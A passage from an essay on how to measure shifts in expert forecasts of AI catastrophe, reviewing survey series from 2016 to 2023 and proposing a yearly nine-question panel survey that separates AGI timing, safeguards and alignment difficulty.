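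The panel's forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress come from a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' overall forecast of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the institute repeats the questions, it can report whether the conditional risks have changed. To work out how much of a change in the overall forecast came from those risks and how much from the scenarios' probabilities, it would also need each person's probability for every scenario and their estimate of the risk under it.

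The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) counts from the arrival of AGI, so the period of danger doesn't shrink as the calendar moves on. But it doesn't specify how much warning people had before AGI arrived. In October 2025, the forecast was 2%, with 142 forecasters. Anyone can join or stop updating, so a later rise could come from newcomers. Newcomers could also explain the rise in Metaculus' forecast that governments would respond inadequately to a deadly AI disaster.

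In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly forecasts of AI risk from a group of leading AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also estimate how the risks change if AI capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. This is a repeated conditional series on catastrophe, but it tracks the views of AI models rather than people. It may also have panel drift, since a new model could give a different answer from its predecessor after reading the same news. The institute could measure this by running both models for a few weeks.

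### What the surveys of AI researchers allow

The longest series began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", the task-based version of human-level AI described above, would exist at some point. They assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and the research group AI Impacts repeated the original in 2022 and 2023.

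| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Extremely bad outcome: median / mean | Alignment "harder" or "much harder" than other AI problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% / 9% | Not given |
| 2019 (looser definition of human-level AI) | 2060 | 2% / not given | Not given |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% / 14% | 57% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% / 9% | 57% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer and the mean risk fell by about a third. This resembles the worked example, in which AGI comes sooner but seems less dangerous, but it is weak evidence because the median risk didn't change. The mean fell because fewer people gave high answers. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

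However, when a question didn't assume human-level AI, researchers' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose slightly, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. Oddly, the 2023 figure is well above the 9% that researchers gave when they assumed human-level AI. That question listed five outcomes, good and bad, which may have led people to assign less probability to the worst one.

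The condition has no date, so the answers depend on when respondents expect it to be met as well as how dangerous they think that would be. If they thought an earlier arrival was more dangerous, the 13-year shift should have raised their risk estimates, and something else must have more than offset the increase. But in 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and the rest chose the current speed. We therefore can't tell whether the earlier date raised or lowered the average estimate.

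The shift in dates may not be entirely a response to evidence either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers updated on real progress or continued an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away.

The 2023 survey also drew on a wider sample, covering researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that people from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider recruitment probably doesn't explain the fall. But only about 15% of the people they contacted took part, and the earlier survey's respondents could have differed in other ways.

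The direct question about alignment is the most useful here because it doesn't depend on dates or laws. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 31% of respondents called alignment harder than other problems in AI and 26% called it much harder. In 2023, the figures were 36% and 21%, so the total stayed at 57% and opinion, if anything, became slightly milder. But because respondents were comparing alignment with other AI problems, the unchanged total could mean that alignment had come to look easier too, if ChatGPT and its successors made those other problems look easier.

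Two studies could have shown whether individuals changed their minds. Among Zhang and colleagues' 49 returning respondents, the expected date of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The new sample's date was only two years later than in 2016. For the outcomes of human-level AI, the researchers combined new and returning respondents, so their results don't show whether anyone's estimate of the danger changed. In 2022, AI Impacts gave earlier participants the same questions again to compare their answers, but its summary of the results doesn't report those answers separately.

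The published results stop in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods describes the results as "coming soon". Since 2023, researchers have learned a great deal about how AI systems behave, but the survey series can't yet show whether this changed their views.

### Questions that could measure the change

A survey could do much better with nine numbers from each respondent, collected once a year from the same panel:

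1. The probability that AGI arrives within ten years of the survey (one number).
2. The probability that a listed set of safeguards is in force five years from the survey, if AGI arrives within ten years and if it doesn't (two numbers).
3. The risk of human extinction caused by AI within 50 years of the survey, in each of the four resulting futures (four numbers).
4. The same risk with nothing assumed (one number).
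5. The probability that alignment would fail even under favourable conditions (one number).

The first three questions are enough for the two-by-two decomposition. The fourth is a check, since the survey software can calculate the overall risk from the other answers and show respondents any difference from their answer to the fourth. Every period starts on the survey date, so respondents always assume the same amount of warning.

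Asking about the risk given AGI within a set number of years doesn't hold everything else fixed. Someone who answers in 2030 starts with more safety research than someone who answered in 2026, so the forecast risk given AGI within ten years should fall a little each year if that research is going as expected. Even a flat forecast could therefore be a sign that the research has gone worse than expected.

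The question about alignment has to rule out other reasons for worry. It could read: "Suppose a developer is able to build AGI but first spends ten years on alignment, with 1,000 capable researchers and the AI tools of 2026. It has no rivals, and nobody will misuse the system. What is the probability that the system would still pursue goals its developer didn't intend and couldn't correct?" If the answers rose from one year to the next, respondents would very probably have come to see alignment as harder, because the question fixes the time, the effort and the developer's conduct.

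People would find this tiring. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study spent about 20 minutes on each question, so four futures could take well over an hour. AI Impacts estimated that the whole 2022 survey of AI researchers took about 15 minutes. Its organisers kept it short by giving each person a random selection of questions. That wouldn't work here because the decomposition needs all the probabilities and risks from the same person.

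More detail would quickly make the problem worse. Splitting the dates into three periods would raise the count from nine numbers to 13, and then adding another yes-or-no condition, such as whether leading companies share their safety research, would raise it to 25. Most experts would probably answer carefully for no more than two dates and two policies.

The other drawback is losing respondents. If researchers matched only 49 of every 352 people, as Zhang and colleagues did after about three years, they would need to start with more than 700 to end up with 100. Paying people helps. When Grace and colleagues tested a $50 reward in 2023, it raised the response rate so much that they offered it to everyone. LEAP already surveys its panel every month, so it could use one survey a year to ask for these nine numbers.

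A smaller group should answer twice, a few weeks apart, to show how much the forecasts vary when little has happened. The forecasts of dates may need this check more than the forecasts of risk, because the superforecasters in the trees study were less consistent about how likely events were than about the danger that would follow.
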